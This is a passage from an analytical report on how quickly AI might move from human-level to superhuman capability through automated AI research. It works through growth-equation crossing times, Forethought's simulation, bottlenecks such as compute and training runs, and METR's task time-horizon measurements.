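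Tadepalli finds that capability probably does improve fast enough, with returns of 3.45 (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22). Efficiency is the more likely obstacle, because its returns are only just above 1. Both conditions hold in 49% of the simulation runs, though Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. Measuring how fast efficiency is improving would be most useful, because an explosion occurs in none of the runs in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth.

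The time for the first doubling is also uncertain. Tadepalli's central figure for efficiency growth implies a doubling every nine months, twice the 4.5 months in Chan and colleagues' calculation. Eth and Davidson found doubling times from 25 days for a system that played the video game Dota to 16 months for image recognition, and settled on about six months for language models. In the growth equation, if the first doubling takes twice as long, so does the whole crossing.

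### From the equation to a crossing time

The figures below are an illustration, not a published forecast. They extend Chan and colleagues' calculation in two ways. AI enters the band when progress is already s times as fast as today, and software quality has to double n times between the bottom of the band and the top:

crossing time = (4.5 months ÷ s) × (1 − 0.76^n) ÷ 0.24

Ten doublings (n = 10) would improve software about a thousandfold. According to Forethought, effective compute, which combines the amount of compute with how efficiently software uses it, has recently grown about tenfold a year, so a thousandfold gain equals about three years of recent AI progress from all sources. GPT-2, which mostly produced rambling text, came out roughly three years before the first ChatGPT.

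Other rough estimates of the width are similar. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate that getting from a superhuman AI researcher to superintelligence would take 114 years of human research. With β at 1.01 in the growth equation, each doubling takes a fixed staff about twice as long as the one before, so if the first takes 4.5 months, 114 years is enough for about eight doublings. Forethought cites a wider estimate by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which a millionfold gain, or 20 doublings, leads to a thousand times as many AI researchers. Each would think four times as fast and exceed the top human expert by about three times the gap between the top expert and a median one. This is more than the AI Futures Project's definition of superintelligence requires, so the band may be narrower than 20 doublings.

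With ten doublings, the crossing takes:

| Pace when AI enters the band | Crossing time |
|---|---|
| Same as today (s = 1) | 17.5 months |
| 10 times today's (s = 10) | 53 days |
| 100 times today's (s = 100) | 5 days |

Doubling the width of the band adds little time. At s = 1, 20 doublings take 18.7 months, only about five weeks longer than ten. Each doubling is so much faster than the last that even an infinite number would fit into 18.75 months. Ord describes a 1985 example of the same mathematics by the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff. If computing speed doubles after two years, and AI researchers running on those computers then need only one year for the next doubling, then half a year, and so on, speed becomes infinite after four years. No real process could do this, but the formula could be roughly right over many doublings before it fails, and in that range a wide band gives people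 hardly more time than a narrow one.

It matters much more where in this sequence the band begins. After nine doublings the next one takes about 12 days, and after fifteen it takes about two. The following table uses a band only five doublings wide and starts the clock at full automation, at today's pace:

| Doublings before AI enters the band | Time to cross five doublings |
|---|---|
| 0 | 14 months |
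| 5 | 3.5 months |
| 10 | 27 days |
| 15 | 7 days |

A company that plans to stop a little after full automation could therefore have more than a year to do so. If it chose a level ten doublings later, it would go from that level to five doublings past it in less than a month. Nobody knows exactly what AI will be able to do after each doubling, so an error of a few doublings in choosing the stopping level would be hard to notice in advance.

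Calendar time is also a poor guide to how much of the band remains. Suppose the band is ten doublings wide, progress starts at today's pace, and a company needs three months to get from a warning to a halt. To stop just before the top, it has to begin stopping about 14.5 months into the crossing. By then, more than four fifths of the time has passed, but AI has made only a little over half of the doublings. If progress starts at ten times today's pace, the crossing takes less than three months, so the company would have to begin stopping before AI entered the band.

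### If r is 1 or lower

Since r could easily be 1 or lower, the table below repeats the calculation with other values. The number of doublings (ten), the length of the first doubling at today's pace (4.5 months) and β (1.01) stay the same, while λ changes to give each value of r.

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Crossing time at s = 1 | At s = 10 | At s = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
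| 1.89 | 54% | 9.7 months | 29 days | 3 days |
| 1.39 | 76% | 17.5 months | 53 days | 5 days |
| 1.07 | 95% | 3 years | 3.6 months | 11 days |
| 1 | 100% | 3 years 9 months | 4.5 months | 14 days |
| 0.7 | 123% | 11.5 years | 14 months | 6 weeks |

If progress starts at today's pace, the crossing would take over a decade at r = 0.7 and less than a year at r = 1.89. But a large initial speed-up can make the crossing fast even when r is below 1. At s = 100 and r = 0.7, progress slows with every doubling, so there is no runaway feedback loop, yet AI still crosses the band in six weeks. For a pause, the speed of progress when automated researchers start work matters at least as much as whether r is above or below 1, which is the focus of much of the debate about an intelligence explosion.

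In discussing risk, Ord notes that even if AI only made research ten times faster, without further acceleration, the field would make a decade of progress each year. This corresponds to the row for r = 1, where crossing the band at a tenfold pace takes four and a half months.

A low r also changes which part of the crossing is fastest. When r is above 1, the time between doublings keeps shrinking, so the last part of the band is the most dangerous. When r is below 1, progress is fastest right after full automation, and a company that was counting on having time then to prepare its halt could miss the period when it most needed one.

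Watching the first few doublings would show which case applies if r is 1.39, because they would take 4.5, 3.4 and 2.6 months. If r is 1.07, they would take 4.5, 4.3 and 4.1 months, and current measurements are far too rough to distinguish that from a steady pace. More fundamentally, Ord notes that measurements over a limited period can't prove that an explosion will or won't happen, because poor returns could later improve and good returns could worsen. He still counts high measured returns as evidence that one will happen.

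### Forethought's simulation

Forethought's Davidson and Houlden ran the most detailed published version of this calculation in August 2025. They define full automation as AI that can replace each human researcher at a company with 30 equally capable AI systems, each thinking 30 times as fast. This gives the company 900 times as much research labour. They then simulate software progress with a fixed stock of chips many times, varying the uncertain inputs.

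The first input is the initial speed-up in software progress. Answers from five surveyed researchers implied a speed-up of about 10 times when they estimated the overall effect, and 28 times when they estimated each source of speed-up separately. Estimates of how much each researcher would slow down with less compute implied 21 times. Davidson and Houlden's simple economic model gave 15 times. In this model, thinking 30 times as fast speeds up progress about 5.5 times, and having 30 times as many researchers multiplies that by another 2.8. Davidson and Houlden chose a range of 2 to 32 with a lower median, 8, partly because weaker AI will already have found some of the easiest improvements. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* discusses a formula that caps the speed-up at about 30 even with unlimited AI labour.

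To estimate r, they start from 1.4, an Epoch AI figure for training efficiency in computer vision, and adjust it five times:

1. More efficient training also allows more capable models, which they count as worth about twice as much as the efficiency alone. This raises r to 2.8.
2. Improvements made after the main training run, such as better prompting and tools, raise it to 4.
3. A fixed supply of compute for experiments lowers it to 3.
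4. Researchers can no longer find methods that work only on ever larger stocks of chips, which lowers it to 1.7.
5. The easiest software improvements will be gone by the time AI does all the research, which lowers it to 1.2.

The first adjustment doubles r and the fourth nearly halves it, so a moderate change to either could push the result below 1. Davidson and Houlden use a range for r of 0.4 to 3.6. When values are spread evenly across that range on a logarithmic scale, r is greater than 1 in 58% of cases. Their estimate of a roughly 60% chance that progress initially accelerates therefore follows from the range they chose.

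The simulation also includes a ceiling on software improvement, which the simple growth equation lacks. Davidson and Houlden assume that the first fully automated researcher takes about 10^28 calculations to train, compared with perhaps 10^24 for a human brain's lifetime of learning. Matching the brain would then be a 10,000-fold gain, or four orders of magnitude, and they allow for between two and six. They then guess how much better than the brain a learning system could be. An AI could, for example, learn from far more data than a person sees, and that data could be much more relevant and better organised. Copies might also share what they know directly instead of through language. Altogether, they estimate that software could improve by 6 to 16 orders of magnitude before reaching the ceiling. In the simulation, r falls with every doubling and reaches zero at the ceiling.

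The results give the chance that software alone produces a given amount of AI progress within a given time. Davidson and Houlden measure that progress in years at the recent pace, which includes progress from more compute.

| Amount of progress | Chance within one year | Chance within four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

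A version of the model in which AI speeds up research gradually before full automation gives nearly the same chance of three years' progress in one year, but raises the chance of ten years' progress to about 30%. Davidson and Houlden think progress won't average 30 times the recent pace over a whole year without a major change in how developers build AI. They call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and say the distance to the limits is especially uncertain.

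Under their median assumptions, software has recently doubled every three months, with each doubling worth as much as having twice as many AI researchers. At eight times that pace, a doubling takes about 11 days. Half of recent progress came from software, so achieving three years of total progress from software alone requires six years of software progress, or 24 doublings. If the pace stayed constant, this would take about nine months.

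The pace stays almost constant in this case. The simulation uses a lower value than Chan and colleagues do for the effect of extra labour (0.3 instead of 1.40), so with r at 1.2, each doubling at first takes about 97% as long as the one before. After software has improved by a few orders of magnitude, r drops below 1 and progress slows. Most of the speed in Forethought's median case therefore comes from the jump when automated researchers start work, and the feedback loop adds little. The illustration based on Chan and colleagues' numbers starts with the same eightfold jump but covers three years of progress in about 67 days, mainly because its doublings get shorter much faster.

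Both calculations assume that the company never slows down. In Forethought's scenario, nobody pauses to understand what the AI systems have found, check that the next system is safe or consider legal risks. If a company did pause for any of these, the crossing would take longer.

### What a crossing in days would require

In the illustration, AI crosses ten doublings within a week only if progress is at least about 76 times as fast as today when AI enters the band. If r is 1, progress would have to be nearly 200 times as fast. Forethought's highest value for the initial speed-up is 32, and at that speed the crossing takes 17 days when r is 1.39.

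Progress could also reach such a pace after full automation but before AI enters the band. If it starts at ten times today's pace and r is 1.39, nine doublings take about seven weeks and bring it to more than 100 times today's pace. AI would then cross a band of five doublings in about four days. This gradual acceleration is more plausible than an immediate hundredfold jump, and it would give several weeks of warning to anyone who treated full automation as the signal to stop. Anyone who waited for a later signal would face a crossing just as fast as if there had been no warning.

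Either way, companies would have to turn ideas into better AI very quickly. When progress starts at 100 times today's pace, the tenth doubling takes less than three hours, and in that time the AI researchers would have to find improvements, test them and put them into the systems doing the research. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the generation time, and argues that the standard equation hides its importance by treating improvement as continuous. Feedback from a microphone too close to a speaker seems continuous only because the sound takes so little time to go round. But in AI research, a loop that involves training a new model can take months.

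Some loops are much shorter. An AI system could rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but Ord expects such changes to soon stop producing gains if the model stays the same. He thinks it very unlikely that generation times can approach zero. If they reach a minimum, and each trip around the loop improves AI by the same proportion, progress becomes exponential, fast but at a steady rate. With one doubling per trip and a minimum of one week, ten doublings would take at least ten weeks, even with unlimited research labour. Crossing the band in days would require much shorter loops or far larger gains from each one.

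## Testing the calculation against the limits on AI research

In the growth equation, better software speeds up research the moment someone finds it, and any number of researchers can work at once. But real AI researchers have to train models, run experiments, gather data and wait for results. In the illustration above, ten doublings fit into a week only if progress is already about 76 times as fast as today when AI enters the band. A limit that keeps progress well below that pace therefore rules out crossing the band in days.

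Cunningham and colleagues explain how such limits combine. Better algorithms make AI more capable, which helps it find better algorithms. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its links, so one weak link can keep progress from accelerating even if the others are strong. At present the weak link seems to be how much a better model helps with research, which is about 9% per point on Epoch AI's capability index, compared with the 15% needed. The 9% is probably too high, because it assumes that AI makes Anthropic's engineers about four times as fast, as they reported.

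### Training runs and the delay between rounds

A training run for a leading model can last three months or more. If every step through the band between human-level and superhuman AI needed a new run, AI could not cross it in days, however good the researchers were.

Developers can get around this in two ways. They can keep improving a model after its main training run, by training it further on particular tasks or giving it better tools. They can also make training more efficient, which shortens runs. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the training needed to match GPT-2 by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. The same gain would shrink a three-month run to about three hours.

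However, developers can't use the same efficiency gain both to shorten a training run and to make the model more capable. Suppose each doubling of efficiency needs a new run, the first run takes 90 days, and developers put half of each gain into speed and half into capability. Each run is then about 29% shorter than the last, and ten runs take about ten months, even if the research between them takes no time.

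So a crossing in days would have to rely on improving existing models, and Chan and colleagues say it is unclear how much they can be improved. Davidson and Houlden's adjustments to r, described earlier, imply that improvements made after the main training run account for about 30% of software progress. If these improvements were the only source of progress during the crossing, they would have to arrive about 250 times as fast as they do now.

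Even these improvements take some time to reach the AI systems doing the research. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) adds this delay to the growth equation. Research labour now depends on how good the software was a time D ago, because that is the version the automated researchers are running:

dA/dt = c × A(t)^(1−β) × (k × A(t−D))^λ

When r is above 1, software quality becomes infinite on a definite date if there is no delay, but any fixed delay, however short, keeps it finite at all times. Growth is still faster than exponential, because the total number of doublings is eventually multiplied by r over each period as long as the delay.

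Using the earlier numbers (r = 1.39, ten doublings, 4.5 months for the first doubling at today's pace), this equation gives the starting pace that a one-week crossing would need:

| Delay before researchers benefit from an improvement | Starting pace needed |
|---|---|
| None | About 76 times today's |
| One day | About 230 times today's |
| A week or more | About 35,000 times today's |

The last figure is so high because the researchers would not improve during the crossing, while each doubling would take them about twice as long as the one before. At 100 times today's pace, they would need nearly seven years to find ten doublings. This also rules out saving up new methods for months and then crossing the band in one short training run, unless the difficulty of finding ideas rises much more slowly than the estimates suggest.

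Ord reaches a similar conclusion by treating the loop as a series of separate rounds. In his analysis, capability can become infinite by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit into the time before it. They would fit if each round took half as long as the last, but not if the rounds took a month, then half a month, then a third, then a quarter, no matter how much AI improved in each one.

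Ord thinks an explosion would probably go through three phases. Progress would speed up as AI shortened the rounds, settle into steady exponential growth once they could get no shorter, and then level off near some ceiling. A company can't tell which phase it is in from the doubling time alone, because doublings can also get shorter when each round brings a bigger gain. Ord therefore suggests requiring companies to report how long their rounds take, especially the main training run and the reinforcement learning that follows. If those times fell from months to days, the best reason to dismiss a crossing from human-level to superhuman AI in days would no longer hold.

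### Work that more researchers cannot shorten

Doubling everything in a factory at least doubles its output, because the factory can do the same thing twice. Research doesn't work like this, since two teams that discover the same algorithm have produced only one. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that standard growth models ignore this problem when the workforce gets very large.

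Trammell's example is a robot factory that wants to make robots more cheaply. No number of today's engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably several times over. Better tools, such as an accurate simulator of the production line, would let them test many ideas at once. Trammell calls such tools parallelization technology, and assumes that useful research effort is limited by whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up and recombining their work.

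What happens after AI research is automated then depends on how fast parallelization technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as the research workforce grows, the standard equation still holds.
- If it improves more slowly than the workforce but faster than the technology the researchers are working on, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to support exponential growth, automation may make progress faster without making it accelerate indefinitely.

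AI research is difficult partly because some computations in an experiment have to wait for earlier ones. More chips let researchers run more experiments at once, but they don't shorten each experiment as faster chips would. Researchers also can't try every combination of parameter values at once, because a model with 10 trillion parameters would have 2^(10 trillion) combinations even if each parameter could take only two values.

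The other part is coordination. A million researchers are useful only if they have different ideas and learn from each other's results. Copies of an AI system tend to share the same biases, and Trammell suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to develop quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Niels Bohr.

On the other hand, AI systems have some big advantages over people here. A new copy can start with everything the others know, and copies can share code and experiment logs without onboarding. Trammell expects that this could make research much easier to divide up, but that the gain would come only once, when AI takes over from people. He also thinks developers should eventually be able to make AI researchers more varied than human ones.

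This makes the growth equation's most extreme results implausible, such as a first doubling in 12 minutes once a company has a thousand times as many researchers. It doesn't rule out progress 76 times as fast as today's, because nobody has measured how much AI research can be done in parallel. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem for a fixed time, to find the group size at which adding agents stops helping. Repeating the test with better coordination tools would show how quickly that size changes.

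### Computing power for experiments

Automated researchers need compute for their experiments as well as for their own thinking, and a company can't add much in a few days. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's stock of AI chips doubles every seven months, growing about 2% a week.

Whether scarce compute holds back progress depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, researchers can make up for scarce compute by thinking harder, for example by designing or choosing experiments better. When σ is below 1, the lack of compute for experiments eventually holds back progress, however many researchers there are.

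Suppose compute makes up two thirds of research spending, as Ho and Whitfill estimated for OpenAI, and the amount of it is fixed. The standard formula then gives these limits on how much unlimited AI labour could increase research effort:

| σ | Greatest possible increase in research effort |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.5 times |
| 0.8 | 5 times |
| 0.9 | 38 times |
| 1 or more | No limit |

If progress rises in proportion to effort, a pace 76 times today's requires a σ above about 0.91. When σ is exactly 1, the pace has no fixed limit, but compute still weakens the feedback loop. With the values of λ and β used earlier, progress would accelerate only if compute made up less than about 28% of research effort.

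Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over this period. If companies respond by using far more compute per employee, that suggests compute and researchers can easily replace each other.

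In Whitfill and Wu's first version of the analysis, companies used about 2.58% more compute per employee when wages rose by 1% relative to the price of compute. This puts σ at 2.58, which would let AI labour largely replace additional compute.

The second version counts experiments instead of raw compute. It assumes that researchers need to test ideas on models close to the size of the leading ones. Those models have grown so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies kept paying for the experiments. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, adding researchers does not speed up research unless the number of experiments also increases.

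The two results would lead to opposite conclusions about an explosion, and neither is reliable. Both use only 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The second version therefore assumes that the number of large experiments a company could run never changed, although this is one of the things it needs to measure. A later estimate, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, suggests that OpenAI used about nine times as much compute for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio had stayed the same, but nobody knows whether it did.

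There is some reason to prefer the second version. Accounting for the size of the leading models completely changed the result, which should not have happened if raw compute were the right measure. More efficient algorithms don't solve the problem either, because they reduce the compute needed for experiments and increase the size of the leading models in the same proportion, as long as companies keep training the largest models they can.

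Small experiments could solve this problem if they reliably predicted what would work in large models. If a test at a thousandth of full scale is good enough, a company can run a thousand of them with the compute needed for one full-scale test. Whitfill and Wu treat the ability to extrapolate from small experiments as fixed. Chan and colleagues point out that researchers can already make some predictions from very small experiments, and that AI may find ways to make better ones.

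The quality of the ideas also matters. Inference Magazine's *How much economic growth from AI should we expect, how soon?* argues that when experiments are the scarce resource, running an AI researcher whose ideas are only as good as the best human's is pointless, because the company already has more ideas of that quality than it can test. An AI that predicts better than people which experiments will succeed would make the same chips more productive. If this is right, compute would hold back progress most near the bottom of the band, and less as AI's judgement improved.

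### Methods that work only at larger scale

A fixed stock of chips could also reduce the value of the ideas, because some algorithms help large training runs much more than small ones. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that better methods for the main training run made it about 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale, but only 1.5 times at small scale.

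Most estimates of software progress assume that capability depends on algorithm quality (A) multiplied by training compute (T). Cunningham and colleagues contrast this with an extreme case:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose A and T are both 100, so capability is 10,000. If researchers make the algorithms ten times better without adding compute, the smaller of the two numbers is still 100 and capability doesn't change. Under the usual assumption, it would be ten times higher. Both assumptions give much the same result as long as A and T grow together, so past progress is a poor guide to what would happen with fixed compute.

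The reply is that researchers found algorithms for larger and larger runs because companies planned to do those runs. If compute stopped growing, researchers would look for better ways to use what they had, as academic groups with few chips already do. AIs doing research would have the same incentive.

If efficiency gains fell to the small-scale rate of 1.5 times a year, the first doubling would take about 20 months at today's pace, not 4.5. Completing ten doublings in a week would then require progress about 350 times as fast as today's. This is only a rough guide, because a leading company's chips would still be working at a large scale, and the researchers could change what they look for.

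### Tasks that still need people

Until AI can do every part of the research, the parts it can't do can delay the rest. According to Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, AI's effect on a field depends on the share of research tasks it can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the other tasks limit the result.

In Tadepalli's model, people can concentrate on the remaining tasks as AI takes over others. The table gives the most that research effort could increase with unlimited AI labour. The middle column assumes that doing more of one task cannot make up for doing less of another. The last column uses Tadepalli's assumption that it partly can.

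| Share of tasks AI can do | If no task can replace another | With partial replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 80% | 5 times | 62 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 134,000 times |

A 76-fold increase would require AI to do nearly 99% of the tasks in the first case, but only about 82% in the second. Progress could therefore become very fast before full automation if the remaining tasks are not too essential. With a fixed stock of chips, AI labour would also be limited, so the real increases would be smaller.

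In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) find that such bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if AI takes over tasks fast enough. They model research in several sectors at once, with progress in each helping the others and economic growth paying for more research. In a simple simulation, fully automating software research and 5% of the work in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years. This is evidence that an explosion can happen even if some tasks are hard to automate, but it is little evidence about whether AI could go from human-level to superhuman in days. Chan and colleagues add that nobody has data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

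If the band starts at full automation, these tasks mostly affect when AI enters it, because AI must be able to do them before it enters and they no longer slow it down afterwards. Cunningham and colleagues report that in May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic put a 60% chance on AI being able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

Uneven automation could also cause a false alarm. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of model training and progress then stalls. Suppose two necessary processes each use half of the compute, and AI cuts one of them to almost nothing. Total compute use falls by about half, which is a single doubling of efficiency, and further work on that process can save very little. METR saw something like this on a small scale when it had agents speed up the training of a small language model. The agents found cheap improvements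 at first, but their gains mostly levelled off after a few thousand dollars of spending per run.

### Data and skills that are hard to check

AI systems also need data to learn from. Internet text is running short, and people may struggle to write useful examples for AI that is better than they are. Cunningham and colleagues cite the AI researcher Beren Millidge's argument that most algorithmic progress is really progress in data, such as filtering out bad text or creating better training tasks. If so, a software-driven explosion would need a constant supply of new and better data.

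This may not be a serious obstacle for AI research. An AI agent can change a training method, see whether the resulting model is better, and learn from the result. Chan and colleagues note that progress in mathematics and coding already relies on this kind of fast, checkable feedback. They expect fields such as biology to depend more on feedback from the real world, which is slower, more expensive and less clear.

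AI could therefore become superhuman at some kinds of work but not others. Cunningham and colleagues think a "narrow" acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one, with AI improving very fast at optimising algorithms but much more slowly at messier work. Ord argues that even unlimited compute might not make today's kinds of AI good at tasks whose answers can't be scored cleanly.

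Such an AI might take years to reach the top of the band if superintelligence is defined to cover virtually all cognitive tasks. But a company that wanted to pause could not rely on this, because an AI that was superhuman only at software and mathematics could still be very dangerous. It might also discover a way of learning that needs far less data, which Cunningham and colleagues say could quickly turn narrow progress into broad progress.

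### The case that the limits add up

The sceptics' best argument is that the parts of research AI speeds up least will limit the overall gain, even if none of these limits is absolute. Suppose a research project takes 100 days, with 50 spent thinking and writing code and 50 spent running experiments, training models and collecting data. If AI makes the thinking and coding a thousand times faster, the project still takes just over 50 days. To make the project 76 times faster overall, AI would have to cut it to about 32 hours, which would mean shortening every slow step, including those nobody noticed because human work took longer.

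Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett argued in 2025 that most of AI's value will come from automating the wider economy, not research. They think research jobs need such a broad range of skills that AI will be doing much of the economy's other work before it can do research without people. Nathan Lambert, who has trained open language models at the Allen Institute for AI, made a similar case the same year in *Brakes on an intelligence explosion*. He pointed out that companies train their models to be broadly useful, and that much of their progress comes from slow, careful work on data.

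Nobody has yet seen software and research labour speed up while compute stays fixed. If each limit removes part of the speed-up, the remaining speed-up could be far smaller than the growth equation predicts, even though no single study shows a limit that would stop it completely.

The argument is weaker against a crossing that takes months. AI researchers would also work on the slow steps, and companies would have years of partial automation to find and shorten them. Even if all the limits together kept progress to ten times today's pace, with no further acceleration, AI would cross ten doublings in four and a half months. A company that needs three months to halt would have little room for error.

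### Could a new kind of AI remove the limits?

These limits all apply to AI as companies build it now. In *Foom & Doom* (2025), Steven Byrnes, who researches how to make brain-like AI safe, argues that superintelligence will come from a different kind of AI. He thinks the human brain uses a fairly simple and very powerful learning algorithm that nobody has discovered yet. People can work out new fields of science from relatively little experience and without being shown the answers, while language models learn mainly by imitating huge amounts of human text. In his view, once someone finds such an algorithm, a small group with modest hardware could go from an unimpressive system to superintelligence with very little further research.

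If Byrnes is right, most of the limits above would no longer apply. The new AI would not need enormous training runs, so experiments would need little compute and rounds could be short. It would learn from its own experience, which would reduce the need for data from people. Forethought estimates that a brain learns with about a ten-thousandth of the compute that training the first automated researcher will take. Closing that gap would take about 13 doublings, more than the whole band in the illustration, and a single discovery might account for most of them.

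One objection comes from Paul Christiano's 2018 argument against sudden takeoffs in general. He said that before anyone builds an extremely capable AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one. People would find uses for the early versions and invest in them, so progress would be more gradual. Byrnes answers that early versions would look worse than the language models people already had, so they might attract little attention until they were close to working.

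Learning also takes time, even with an excellent algorithm. A person needs about 20 years of experience to become a capable adult. An AI would need about ten weeks if it learned 100 times as fast, and about one week if it learned 1,000 times as fast. Copies of the AI could learn different things at the same time, but this would help only if they had a good way to combine what they learned.

The biggest uncertainty is whether such an algorithm exists in a form simple enough to find. Researchers have looked to the brain for ideas for decades, and evolution may have built in much of what makes people learn so well. But the brain is proof that learning with far less data is physically possible, and millions of AI researchers could join the search. The discovery might therefore come during an explosion that started with ordinary language models, when a company already thought it knew how fast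 progress could go.

### Which limits rule out a crossing in days

| Effect | Limit | What would change it |
|---|---|---|
| Rules out days while it lasts | Each improvement needs a new, full training run | Large gains from improving existing models |
| | Improvements take a week or more to reach the AI researchers | Rounds of a day or less |
| Mainly delays the start | Some research tasks still need people | AI that can do the whole research process |
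| | Better models don't yet help research enough for progress to accelerate by itself | A gain of about 15% in research productivity per index point |
| Not yet measured | Compute for experiments | Tests that vary compute and AI labour separately |
| | The number of researchers who can usefully work at once | Trammell's test with growing groups of agents |
| | Methods that work only at larger scale | Research aimed at using a fixed amount of compute better |
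| | Data for skills that are hard to check | Evidence that gains in checkable tasks carry over to others |

The limits that rule out a crossing in days depend on how companies make AI now, so a new way of learning could remove them with little warning. Compute for experiments is the most important unmeasured limit, because its effect could range from almost nothing to stopping an explosion. Companies could measure this effect directly by giving similar research teams different amounts of compute and AI labour and comparing their progress.

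## Judging whether AI can carry out long research projects

An AI that can only do tasks that take a few hours still depends on people to choose the problem, notice dead ends and decide what to try next, so the research goes at their pace. An AI that could carry out a year-long project from start to finish would work at its own pace, which makes it conceivable that AI could go from human-level to superhuman in days.

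### How a year of research could fit into days

Suppose an AI can solve a research problem that would take a person a year, and it thinks 30 times as fast as a person. It would do a year of round-the-clock thinking in about 12 days. But researchers work only about 2,000 hours a year, and an AI that never stopped would do that much thinking in under three days. Forethought and the AI Futures Project both assume that future systems will think 30 times as fast as people.

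A company could also run many copies of an AI at once, on separate projects or on parts of the same one, though there is a limit to how many can usefully work in parallel.

Only the thinking gets faster, though. The table shows how long a year-long project would take if the AI thinks 30 times as fast but waits just as long for its experiments.

| Share of the year spent waiting for experiments | Time the AI needs |
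|---|---|
| None | 12 days |
| 10% | 47 days |
| 25% | 100 days |
| 50% | 189 days |

If even a tenth of the time is spent waiting, the project takes nearly seven weeks, and thinking 1,000 times as fast would shorten it by only about ten days. To finish in days, the AI also has to reduce the waiting. It could run experiments in parallel, choose them well enough to need fewer, or predict some results and skip those experiments.

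The argument depends on AI that can do long projects. Doing many short tasks is not enough, because somebody has to divide a year of research into hour-long pieces, and most of the pieces depend on the results of earlier ones. If people do the dividing, their speed limits how fast the research can go.

### How METR measures the length of task AI can do

The most widely used evidence on long tasks is METR's time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, defined it as the time people typically take to complete the tasks that an AI completes half the time. METR pays people with relevant expertise to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and times them. It then gives the same tasks to AI models and fits a curve to each model's results:

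chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a skilled person, h is the model's time horizon, and b determines how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, that chance is one half.

The horizon measures a task's difficulty by how long the task takes a human, not by how long the AI works, so a model might finish a 27-hour task in far less than 27 hours.

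In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that public models had horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers. In March 2025, the longest horizon was about an hour. On METR's largely software tasks, horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. Models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation, and are getting better at tasks that are hard to score.

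Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, which is part of its staff's job, and the staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

### Extending the trend to a working year

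If horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, the time to reach a longer task is:

months needed = 3.6 × log₂(length of task ÷ 27 hours)

A working month is about 167 hours, which is 2.6 doublings, or 9 to 10 months, away. A working year of 2,000 hours is 6.2 doublings, or about 22 months, away. Counting from METR's November report, AI would reach month-long tasks around September 2027 and year-long tasks around October 2028. Chan and colleagues mention similar extrapolations, which they call tentative, that have AI automating months-long research projects by mid-2028.

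The starting figure is uncertain because there are few long tasks to measure with. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in the version of the suite that METR (2026) released in January take a person eight hours or more. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has often had to guess how long people would take on the longest tasks. Cotra gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, which had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The ends of that interval are 3.6 doublings apart, or about 13 months of progress at the current pace. The estimates also depend on choices in the analysis. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

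METR's newer tasks are longer, but the problem will come back. Timing one skilled person on each of 50 tasks that each take a year would require 50 years of paid work.

Multiplying task length by the same factor may also not always add the same difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems and found that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, so some of the early progress was less impressive than it looked. This does little to weaken the recent trend, because the growth from one hour to 27 hours took place above 30 minutes, where difficulty rises fairly steadily with the logarithm of human time. Nobody knows whether that continues for tasks that take people up to a year.

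Reinforcement learning has driven much of the recent progress in coding and mathematics, and companies have been able to increase the compute they use for it much faster than their total compute. They can't keep doing that once it makes up a large share of the total, so the trend could also slow. The trend could instead speed up if AI takes over more of the research.

The biggest doubt is whether METR's tasks resemble real research. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports OpenAI's figures for its own work. OpenAI's agents finish 46% of research tasks that take a person two to four hours, and they fail 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs its models. The research figure suggests that AI succeeds about half the time on tasks of roughly 3 hours, a ninth of METR's best figure.

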